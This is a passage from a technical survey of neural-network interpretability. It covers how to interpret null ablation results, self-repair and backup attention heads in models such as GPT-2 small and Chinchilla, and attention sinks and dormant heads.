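In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which made it look like the most important block in the network. Ten shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average. Over all twelve blocks, the 90% interval for the difference between real and shuffled damage was −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the bounds of ±0.10 that Kousar and Zia had set after a pilot run.

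The paper cautions that this equivalence is easy to reach, because ablating a single block in the largest model does only 0.11 points of damage on average and the equivalence bounds are ±0.10. The share of the damage that depended on content was about as large as in Swin-T, a different image classifier, where the absolute differences were much bigger. Averaging over blocks can also hide effects with opposite signs. In Swin-T the average difference was 0.07 points, but for one block it was 1.25.

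The random intervention also helps interpret an ablation that does no damage. If a random disturbance of the same size at the same place harms the model, the output is evidently sensitive to disturbances there, and the null result is evidence about the particular content removed. If the random disturbance is also harmless, the model may tolerate any change of that size there, and the ablation has hardly tested the component.

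This reasoning depends on matching the disturbances well, which is hard. Ferrara argues that a random direction of equal length usually does too little damage, because it is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, and recommends matching the effect on the output instead. But in the first layer of DeiT-Small, Kousar and Zia's shuffled disturbance did more damage than the real ablation, a drop of 10.1 points against 1.4, perhaps because shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small.

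*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three kinds of control vector. The first were random vectors of the same length, used to test whether size alone could shift the target behaviour. The second were built by the same procedure from shuffled labels, to test whether the procedure alone could shift it. The third disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero.

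For attention heads, a simple alternative is to ablate other heads. Huang compared the top five heads on the copying task with 1,000 random sets of five. The top heads had an average effect of 0.412 on prompts not used to choose them, while the random sets averaged 0.029. This rules out that any five heads would have done as well, but the chosen heads may still matter for text in general. Their effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition, and 7.8% of random sets showed an equally large gap. In a rerun with 500 examples per task, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets matched it.

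Even with good controls and plenty of data, a null result applies only to the intervention that produced it. Kousar and Zia used 50,000 images and found almost no accuracy loss that depended on the content of any single MambaVision block. When they ablated all six attention blocks of the smallest model together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks lowered accuracy by at most 7.8 points.

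## Redundancy and self-repair among attention heads

Attention heads in language models can compensate for each other, much as the six MambaVision blocks seem to. When intervening on a head has no effect, this is evidence that the model doesn't use the head only if no other component compensated. Researchers have measured in some detail how much the rest of a model can compensate.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

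Wang and colleagues found backup heads in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Ablating the three they knew of had lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated their search with those three ablated, measuring each head's direct effect on the logits (the effect that doesn't pass through other heads). Different heads were now writing the answer, and the team called the eight with the largest direct effect backup name movers.

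In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads already behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. So the backups are active even while the name movers are working, with some doing the same job weakly and others doing something different.

A circuit without the backups can look complete. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by ablating all the heads outside it, and the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit with no backups or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, so it scored better on this test than the 26-head circuit. The omission showed up only when they ablated the same heads in both the smaller circuit and the full model. The full model then did much better because it still had its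 backups.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. This training technique switches off random parts of a network at each step, which favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 factual prompts, each naming a subject and a relation, such as the baseball player Honus Wagner and the sport he played. On each prompt they ablated one attention layer at the last position, using its outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements. They measured how much every later layer added to the logit of the model's preferred answer before and after the ablation.

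In one example, they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and those of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. (They concede that the name is not quite accurate, since the model still loses something on average.)

They also found that late MLPs in this model compensate in a different way. These MLPs often lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. Their share of the compensation grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and at layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it. The compensation also tracked the lost contribution most closely at that layer, where the lost contribution explained 92% of its variance.

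Compensation was incomplete, restoring about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where it was strongest. But McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking components by the damage from ablating them will underrate some of the most important ones.

Nobody has established why models learn self-repair. A language model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so protecting against such a loss seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of the network, which would make robustness useful during training even without deliberate dropout.

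### Accounting for the missing loss

Self-repair is a change in other components' contributions that offsets part of the loss from an ablation. Suppose a head's own term adds 0.5 to the logit difference, but ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. The logits are a sum of terms if the final rescaling stays fixed, so the other terms must have risen by 0.3 in total:

observed loss = direct effect − self-repair

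0.2 = 0.5 − 0.3

Self-repair has made up 0.3, or 60%, of the direct loss. This is a net figure. Some later components may have lost 0.1 because they relied on the head, while others gained 0.4.

This can be enough to produce a null result. If the standard error is 0.12, a loss of 0.5 would be more than four standard errors from zero, but a loss of 0.2 would not be statistically significant. The researcher would then report no detectable effect for a head that contributes substantially.

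The missing 0.3 can come from backups writing more of the answer or from other components suppressing it less. The final rescaling may also contribute if it isn't held fixed. It divides the stream by its overall size, so when an ablation shrinks the stream, the rescaling makes the remaining contributions larger.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied these routes in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), using replacement values drawn from general text instead of a single task. They attributed self-repair partly to the rescaling and partly to small sets of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head, but do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

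For the name movers of GPT-2 small, it is possible to do the accounting with real numbers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the direct contribution of each group of heads to the logit difference, before and after setting the three name movers to zero. The row for everything else is the remainder. (The study used a single sentence template, so its logit difference starts at 2.57 instead of 3.56.)

| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
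|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Self-repair recovered all but 0.28 of the 2.52 the model lost, or 89%. The backups supplied only about half of this recovery. The rest came from heads outside the documented backup group, whose combined effect had been against the right answer and was now in favor of it. Negative name movers probably account for much of this change, since Wang and colleagues found that these heads push less hard against the answer once the name movers are removed.

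*Conditional Co-Ablation* also tested whether the backups' response affects the output. With the name movers removed, holding the eight backups at their original values lowered the logit difference by 0.57. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 that their direct contributions had gained, which suggests that other components compensated for the frozen backups.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, contrary to the view that it has none. The components that compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the intact model. Ablation removes what they were responding to, so their opposition weakens. An experimenter who only compares the component's presence with its absence cannot distinguish this weakening from a backup switching on, because two points do not show the shape of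 the response.

Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention to see how its effect changed. They had four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". In each model, they found a *core* of one or two neurons that strongly influenced the verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value from the other statement in the pair removed 53–57% of the model's margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

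Let a be the core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, halfway between the two values, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value on the false statement.

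| Value the researcher sets | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation doubles the strength of this neuron's "false" signal on both statements instead of removing the neuron's signal. The doubled signal is wrong for the true statement and correct for the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 if the average comes from equal numbers of true and false statements. If three quarters of the statements are true, the average is 5, and the doses are +0.5 on the true statement and −0.5 on the false one.

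Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later components contribute at each dose. With the core held at the dose, they replaced a later component's value with the one it takes on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

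E(λ) = own + γλ

*Own* is what the component contributes when the core gives no signal either way, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core's signal. A component with negative γ is a *counterweight*, which helps the right answer more (or hurts it less) as the core's signal weakens. A component with positive γ is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal, so its contribution falls as that signal weakens.

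A neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an *own* of −0.39 and a γ of −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. At a dose of 0 the line gives −0.39, and at −1 it gives about zero. Removing the core's signal therefore shrinks the neuron's negative contribution by 0.40, which offsets part of the loss even though nothing has switched on.

### How well the line fits

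The experiments covered 81 components that the core can reach, most of them single neurons and the rest directions within the output of a head or MLP. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 relays. This criterion required only that a component's contribution change with the dose, not that the change be close to linear. The ratio of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

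They tested straightness separately by fitting the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then running the models at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance in the new results, depending on the model, and typically missed by about 9% of a component's range. This accuracy required separate values of *own* for true and false statements. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

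So the response is smooth but only roughly straight. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new results with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the curvature and point out that it hardly changes γ. They also restrict the law to doses between −1 and +1. Beyond −1 the response flattens, and only 10 of the 68 components stay on their lines.

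This restriction matters for ordinary ablation, where the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Mean ablation of head 9.6, one of GPT-2 small's name movers, gives a dose near 0 for the median pair of prompts, but for 40% of pairs the dose falls outside the range where the law holds. For head 9.9 the figure is 8%.

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same experiment on the Mary-and-John task, treating heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten known circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest by far was head 10.7, a negative name mover, with a γ of −0.89. The strongest backup, head 11.2, had a γ of −0.13. Two backups barely responded to the core. The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core.

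These results are somewhat fragile. With a different reference for the intact model, all ten heads pass the test. If the intact model is left out of the fit, two of the later heads fail and a head in layer 8 passes, even though the core comes after that head and cannot affect it.

### Gradual response or switch

The evidence so far suggests that, on average, backups respond gradually as the core's signal weakens, rather than staying flat and switching on past some level. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backups as waking up, but its measurements agree with Ahmad and colleagues. When the experimenters scaled down the three name movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output grew in nearly equal steps, to 103.8%, 107.7%, 111.4% and 115.0% of its original value. The damage from ablating a backup also grew steadily, from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.104 with them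 gone.

But both studies average over hundreds of prompts. If each head switched on abruptly, but at a different level on each prompt, the average could still rise in a nearly straight line. Ruling this out would take dose curves for individual prompts.

The distinction between a counterweight and a backup is also less sharp than the names suggest, and it doesn't change how to interpret a null result. Another Mistral neuron, in layer 24, has an *own* of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. The line gives a contribution of about zero in the intact model, +0.10 at a dose of 0 and +0.19 at a dose of −1. The neuron counts as a counterweight because γ is negative, but it also acts like a backup, contributing almost nothing until the core loses its signal and then supporting the right verdict.

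What the dose law adds is a way to see the capacity for repair before anything breaks. The slope is measurable with a mild intervention, and its size is partly predictable from the model's weights. In the four models, components whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. (The alignment predicted how much a component does in the intact model about equally well, so it is not specific to repair.)

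It is less clear that the law gives self-repair a single mechanism. It describes how much a component's contribution changes, but Ahmad and colleagues leave open how the network produces that change. The role of rescaling also seems to vary. They found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their four models, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that holding the scale fixed in GPT-2 small reduced the growth in the backups' effects by about a fifth. The law also comes mainly from one true-or-false task with a very small core. Rushing and Nanda's conclusion was about general text, where a head may do many things at once, so a clean linear relationship on one task doesn't overturn it.

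### Heads that cancel each other

In all of these cases, components outside the ablated set compensated for the ablation. Ablating a group can also have no effect because its members' effects cancelled each other out.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found this among heads that help models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A function vector is a combination of head outputs that represents such a task. For example, inserting one for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in its prompt. Wang studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and selected candidate heads by how much their output depends on the example labels.

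Each prompt showed four pairs of digits, labelled A or B by a hidden rule, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. One rule, for example, labelled a pair A if its sum was above 7. Wang tested two families of rules, one based on comparisons like this and one on divisibility. Some heads, the *writers*, supported the right label, while others, the *cancellers*, supported the wrong one. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one, in nats.

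| Model and rules | Replacement | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparisons | Zero | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, comparisons | Mean | −0.34 | +0.29 | −0.17 |
| Pythia-1B, divisibility | Zero | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

Removing all fourteen of the Pythia-410M heads had an effect of +0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.07. This null result is precise and is not due to a lack of data or sensitivity. Testing larger groups is the usual remedy for redundancy, but here it hides the effect, so the result does not show that the fourteen heads do nothing.

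The balance was exact only in this one case, and only with zero ablation. Self-repair contributed little to it, since the joint effect of zero ablation was always within 0.09 nats of the sum of the two separate effects.

Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The models scored only 55–61% before the removal, where guessing gives about 50%, so it is uncertain whether removing cancellers would help on a task that a model does well. It could also hurt performance on other tasks. Removing the Pythia-410M cancellers from the comparison task lowered that model's logit for the correct antonym by 1.56 when it was tested on antonyms.

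Ranking heads by the size of their effect doesn't reliably find both groups. On the comparison tasks, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers Wang identified across the three models, but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility tasks, the same ranking found most of the writers but almost none of the cancellers.

### Removing the main heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that examining one component at a time in the intact model can be insufficient to find a backup. The proof constructs a case in which a perfect backup b and an irrelevant component n look identical. Both have an activation of 1. Let q be 1 when the main component is working and 0 when a researcher has removed it, and let the model's output be

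output = base + (q + (1 − q) · b) · w

The irrelevant component, n, does not appear in the formula. In the intact model, q = 1, so b is multiplied by zero and the output is base + w whatever the value of b. Ablating b or n changes nothing, and the gradient of the output with respect to each is zero. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, its gradient and its own ablation effect is therefore the same for both.

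With the main component removed, q = 0 and the output is base + b · w. Since b = 1, the output is still base + w. But ablating b now takes away w, while ablating n still has no effect.

The method follows from the proof. The researcher chooses a set of main heads and measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

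score = effect with the main heads removed − effect with them in place

The subtraction matters because some heads are important both before and after the removal. With it, the score identified the eight documented backups of GPT-2 small at 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using only the effects after removal gave 0.758, and the best of the standard gradient and ablation scores for the intact model reached 0.665. Removing three wrong heads, matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal causes, gave about 0.40, so revealing the backups depends on which heads are removed and not only on the amount of damage.

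The figure of 0.941 makes the ranking look a little better than it is, since only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups and ranking the many irrelevant heads low raises the score. The eight highest-scoring heads included four of the documented backups. The other four may be backups that Wang and colleagues did not list. With the name movers removed, holding all eight selected heads at their original values reduced the logit difference by 0.90. Holding the documented backups reduced it by less, and holding random sets reduced it by 0.27 on average.

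These heads can also be found without ablation. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the last word to "Mary" scores 0.96 with the model intact. This is consistent with the proof, which covers activations, gradients and ablation effects but not attention patterns. The ranking works only because researchers already know what a name mover attends to. A more general clue, whether a head tends to be active on the same prompts as the name movers, scores 0.93.

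Evidence from other circuits is weaker. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared the score with the amount of repair each head carried out in twelve further settings in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12, so the score is a poor guide to which individual heads do the repairing. In eight other models, removing ten high-scoring heads along with the main ones did more damage than removing ten random heads. Removing heads chosen by an existing gradient method did about as much damage on average.

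### The cost of searching for groups

The method takes little compute. With 141 candidates, it requires 283 evaluations of the model, each on the full set of prompts. Testing every candidate against each name mover separately takes 567 evaluations and scored slightly lower, at 0.927, because it misses interactions involving more than one name mover. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, a complete scan took six minutes on one GPU.

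A search that doesn't start from known main heads takes far longer. Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs of heads, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 26 hours. Testing its 178 million groups of three would take about a year. The name movers and their backups form a group of eleven, and even GPT-2 small has about 9 × 10¹⁵ groups of that size.

The shortcut therefore depends on choosing the right main heads. Leaving out some of them does less harm than adding wrong ones. The shortcut still scores 0.94 with only one of the three name movers, but adding four heads from outside the circuit to all three lowers the score to 0.74. If either of two heads is enough on its own, there is no main head to start from.

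Ablating backup heads one at a time can also miss them if they can replace each other. Suppose that any one of heads A, B and C is enough for the right answer, and the researcher removes A. Ablating either B or C then changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score zero. The researcher must remove all three heads together to see that the model can use B and C.

GPT-2 small partly fits this pattern. The effects of ablating each of the eleven heads separately add up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together lowers the logit difference by 1.30. Even then, about half of the original 2.57 remains, so other components must be able to favour "Mary" without any of the documented name movers or backups.

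A guided search can find damaging combinations that nobody would think to test. Wang and colleagues looked for sets of heads whose removal affects their circuit and the full model differently, since a difference would mean the circuit is missing something. Random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced only small differences. They then built sets one head at a time, adding whichever head increased the difference most, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common.

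## Attention heads that write almost nothing

Self-repair makes null results hard to interpret because other components compensate for what an ablation removes. If a head writes almost nothing to the residual stream, there is almost nothing to compensate for, so such heads are the best candidates for components that a model doesn't use.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large percentage of the heads from trained models with little loss of performance. That same year, Elena Voita and colleagues pruned the heads of translation models by training an on/off gate for each one, with similar results.

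If removing a head does no harm, that can support any of three claims. The weakest is that the head is idle on the input tested. A stronger claim is that it is idle on a whole distribution, such as encyclopedia articles or exam questions. The strongest is that the head has no usable capacity, so it would not help on any text, even after more training. Much of the disagreement about these heads comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

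### Attention sinks

A standard attention head cannot set all its weights to zero, because they must add up to 1 even if no position holds anything useful. To set the weights at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of a query vector computed at *i* with a key vector computed at each position *j*, then applies softmax to the resulting scores. It then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

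Many heads solve this problem by putting nearly all the weight on one position whose value vector is close to zero. This position, called an attention sink, is usually the first token, which in many models is a special beginning-of-text marker. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's key is also unusually small, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so its score is still high.

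Suppose a head can attend to a sink and two words, with these invented numbers:

| Position | Score | Exponential of score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 5 | 148.4 | 0.9867 | (0.05, 0) |
| Word 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.0066 | (4, 0) |
| Word 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.0066 | (0, 3) |

output = 0.9867 · (0.05, 0) + 0.0066 · (4, 0) + 0.0066 · (0, 3) ≈ (0.08, 0.02)

The output has a length of 0.08, although the words' value vectors have lengths of 4 and 3. If word 1 had a score of 5 and the sink had 0, the output would be (3.95, 0.02), about 50 times as long. The same head can therefore write a lot or almost nothing, depending on the scores.

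Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that the sink acts as a gate. If its value vector is zero, then

output = (1 − weight on the sink) · (weighted average of the other value vectors)

where the other weights are scaled up to add to 1. In the example, the gate is 0.0133 and the average is (2, 1.5), so the words contribute (0.03, 0.02).

Softmax makes attention sinks unavoidable, at least in a simple case. Ran-Milo (2026) proves this in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* for a task in which a model must write the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If the model attended to ordinary tokens at the other positions, it could write zero there only if their value vectors were close to zero, but then it could not compute their average at the trigger. A single-layer model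 that does the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token, the sink, at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, and a model can solve the task without a sink.

However, a head with a sink isn't necessarily idle. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts a head as having a sink if it puts an average weight of more than 0.3 on the first token, and finds that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B qualify. A head with a weight of 0.3 on the first token still puts 70% of its attention on other tokens.

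### How many heads a model can lose

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve scores for identifying inactive heads. The scores came from six measures, including the average weight on the first token, the size of the value vectors and the size of the head's output. Each measure was taken both in absolute terms and relative to the other heads in the layer. A head counted as inactive if its score crossed a threshold. They then set the outputs of all inactive heads to zero and tested the model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

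Across 14 models, an average of 12.2% of heads (range 5.8% to 20.6%) could be zeroed with accuracy staying within 1% of the original. When heads were chosen only by their attention weight on the first token, 4.6% could be zeroed. For most models, the best score for choosing heads was the average size of a head's output relative to its layer, which also catches heads that spread their attention over several tokens with small value vectors.

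The 12.2% is slightly optimistic, because it uses whichever score and threshold worked best for each model on the same benchmark. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also chose the heads afresh for every input, so a head they zeroed on one question could be active on the next, and the result doesn't mean that an engineer could delete 12.2% of the heads. It does support the claim that many heads are idle on a given input. Because they zeroed the heads together, it is also better evidence than a series of single ablations, which would miss heads that can replace each other.

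In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their average attention weight on the first token while the model answered MMLU questions, then permanently removed the highest-ranking ones. The table gives two models' scores, in percent, before and after pruning at a ratio of 12.5%.

| Test | Gemma-3-4B, intact | Gemma-3-4B, pruned | Qwen3-4B, intact | Qwen3-4B, pruned |
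|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.7 | 59.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.2 | 26.3 | 86.1 | 31.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 75.0 | 54.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.5 | 58.8 | 44.2 | 37.6 |

Pruning attention heads from Qwen3-4B hardly changed its MMLU score but cut its GSM8K score by almost two thirds, so testing only on MMLU would have made the heads seem unimportant. The damage varied between models. Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K score at the same pruning ratio.

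The drop may reflect the length of GSM8K answers rather than a specific role for these heads in mathematics. MMLU requires one choice among four options, while a GSM8K solution is a long series of tokens in which one error can make the answer wrong. If pruning added a 1% chance of such an error at each of 100 tokens, 37% of the otherwise correct solutions would stay correct, which happens to be the share of its score that Qwen3-4B kept. The heads could therefore be making small contributions everywhere, with effects that are noticeable only in long answers. In either case, they are not idle on mathematics problems. They seem less important than most heads, since two established pruning methods left the model with GSM8K scores of 18.8% and 1.7%.

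### Dormant on prose, active on code

A head is dormant on an input if it writes almost nothing for that input, even if it is active on others. The standard example is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) tested on Wikipedia text and GitHub code. On Wikipedia, the head attended mostly to the first token, and zeroing its output hardly changed the model's prediction loss. On code, it attended to many different tokens, and zeroing its output greatly increased the loss. Someone who tested only Wikipedia text would have correctly found that the head had little effect there, but would have been wrong to conclude that it is idle in general.

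Guo and colleagues also trained a one-layer model in which we know exactly when the attention head is active. The text used 64 different characters. Three of them ("t", "e" and the space) were triggers, and the character after a trigger was a copy of the one before it. After the other 61, the next character followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the current one. The model learned to use its attention head for the copying and its MLP for everything else. Zeroing the head made predictions after the triggers worse than random guessing and did not affect the others.

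The condition can be even narrower. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest. Researchers could easily miss what this head does if their test set has no contractions or possessives.

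Sampling more text reduces the risk of missing a head's activity, but only if the text comes from the distribution the claim is about. For example, sampling more Wikipedia articles does not reveal how often a head is active on code.

There is also evidence that some heads are dormant on a much wider range of inputs. Fu and colleagues measured how far each head's gate was open and found that the same small group of heads dominated on different datasets. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared three benchmarks in one version of OLMo-2. The share of inactive heads in each layer stayed about the same across benchmarks when they judged inactivity by output size. When they used weight on the first token instead, inactive heads were concentrated in late layers on MMLU and in early layers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. However, different heads could be inactive on each benchmark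 even if the share is stable, and all three benchmarks consist of short questions in English.

### Small outputs that still matter

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Two heads had nearly the same sink score, which is a head's average attention to the sink, but removing them had opposite effects on a benchmark of questions about videos and their sound. Removing the head with a score of 0.755 raised accuracy by a total of 1.36% over the benchmark's two parts, while removing the head with a score of 0.776 lowered it by 3.91%. These are among the most extreme results from a head-by-head search, which exaggerates such differences, but they show that pruning heads by sink score alone is risky.

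Yoo and colleagues attribute the effects to the sink's value vector, which is small but not zero. Since most positions attend strongly to the sink, the head adds nearly the same vector at all of them, and later layers may rely on this vector. If so, mean ablation would do less damage than zeroing the head, because mean ablation would largely preserve it.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in image models that look the same in a plot of attention weights. A null sink has a tiny value vector, so heads that attend to it write almost nothing. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, which heads copy to many positions. Zeroing the sink's value vector changed the model's final representations little for null sinks and a lot for broadcast sinks. The size of a head's output is therefore a better guide than its attention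 pattern to whether the head is idle.

### Retraining collapsed heads

Even if a head is dormant on all available text, the model might perform better if that head were doing something. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) argues that such heads are damaged rather than redundant. In BLOOM-1b7, a language model with 384 heads, 139 put more than half their attention on the first token and another three had abnormally concentrated attention. Schallon calls the remaining 242 healthy.

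To repair the collapsed heads, Schallon gave them new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero so that they would not disrupt the model at first. Schallon then froze the rest of the model and trained these heads. After two rounds, 379 heads were healthy. Training the collapsed heads from their existing weights revived none of them in 15 passes through the data.

"Healthy" describes only where a head attends, so the count doesn't show that the revived heads are useful. The evidence on performance is mixed. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on a varied set of other prompts. When Schallon repeated the first round of surgery with general web text, perplexity on other web text fell from 32.4 to 29.3, but training part of a model on web text would probably help it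 predict web text anyway. Adding 18 more heads to the original repair, 14 of them healthy, reduced perplexity on the training text further, to 12.70 at its lowest, so the gain is not specific to rescuing collapsed heads.

The repair also replaced the weights whose usefulness was in question, so Schallon revived the head's place in the network with a new computation. This is evidence that the place has usable capacity, but the old head may still have been idle on every input.

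Fu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence about capacity. They trained models from scratch with and without a penalty for leaving some heads' gates much more closed than others'. With standard attention, the penalty raised average benchmark scores from 39.5 to 40.8 at 0.6 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 43.4 at 1 billion, and from 45.5 to 46.8 at 2 billion. Both versions had the same number of heads, so ordinary training had apparently left some of them underused. Designers can use this result when training new models, but it doesn't show that the dormant heads in an existing model contribute anything.

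### Idle, or keeping a gate shut?

Zeroing a dormant head barely changes its output, so a stronger test of causal idleness is to replace that output with the head's output on other text. For example, a researcher could run Llama 2 on a Wikipedia article and insert what the head writes on code. If this changed the prediction, the head would not be causally idle, because the prediction would depend on the head writing almost nothing.

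Experiments on sinks suggest that such changes matter. In the example with two words, deleting the sink leaves them with weights of 0.5 each, and the output grows from (0.08, 0.02) to (2, 1.5). Fesser and colleagues removed attention to null sinks in image models, which disrupted the final representations much more than zeroing the sinks' value vectors did. Giving a null sink an ordinary value vector was also disruptive. Yoo and colleagues largely eliminated the sink pattern in two models by zeroing the largest number in the sink's key. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7% to 37.8% in SALMONN2+.

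Barbero and colleagues suggest that attention sinks limit how much information mixes between positions by keeping heads from writing. In a deep model, too much mixing makes the positions hard to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the first token.

This is a good reason for a head to have a sink, but it doesn't justify keeping the head, since deleting the head also stops it from writing. If its gate is closed on every input, the gate only prevents interference that the head itself would cause, and an engineer can remove both. The Llama 2 head is different because its gate opens on code, and deleting the head would lose what it writes there. Whether a dormant head's gate is useful therefore depends on whether it ever opens on text that the model has to handle. Researchers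 can look for such text with little compute by recording the size of the head's output over a large and varied collection of text, and then ablate the head on the passages where it writes the most.

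## Stability: when the network absorbs a disturbance

A component can write a great deal to the residual stream and still give a null result if later layers absorb or undo a change to it. Such a component is stable, meaning that the model uses it but small disturbances to it fade before they reach the output. A larger change, or a change in another direction, may well affect the output.

### Two response curves

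Disturbing a component once does not show whether it is stable or idle, but disturbing it by increasing amounts often does. If the component is idle, the output stays the same however large the disturbance, whereas if it is stable, the output changes once the disturbance is large enough, sometimes abruptly.

Suppose component A writes 1 on French text and 0 on other text, and a later layer cleans up the value v that it reads:

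clean(v) = 0 if v is below 0.3, 1 if v is above 0.7, and (v − 0.3) / 0.4 in between

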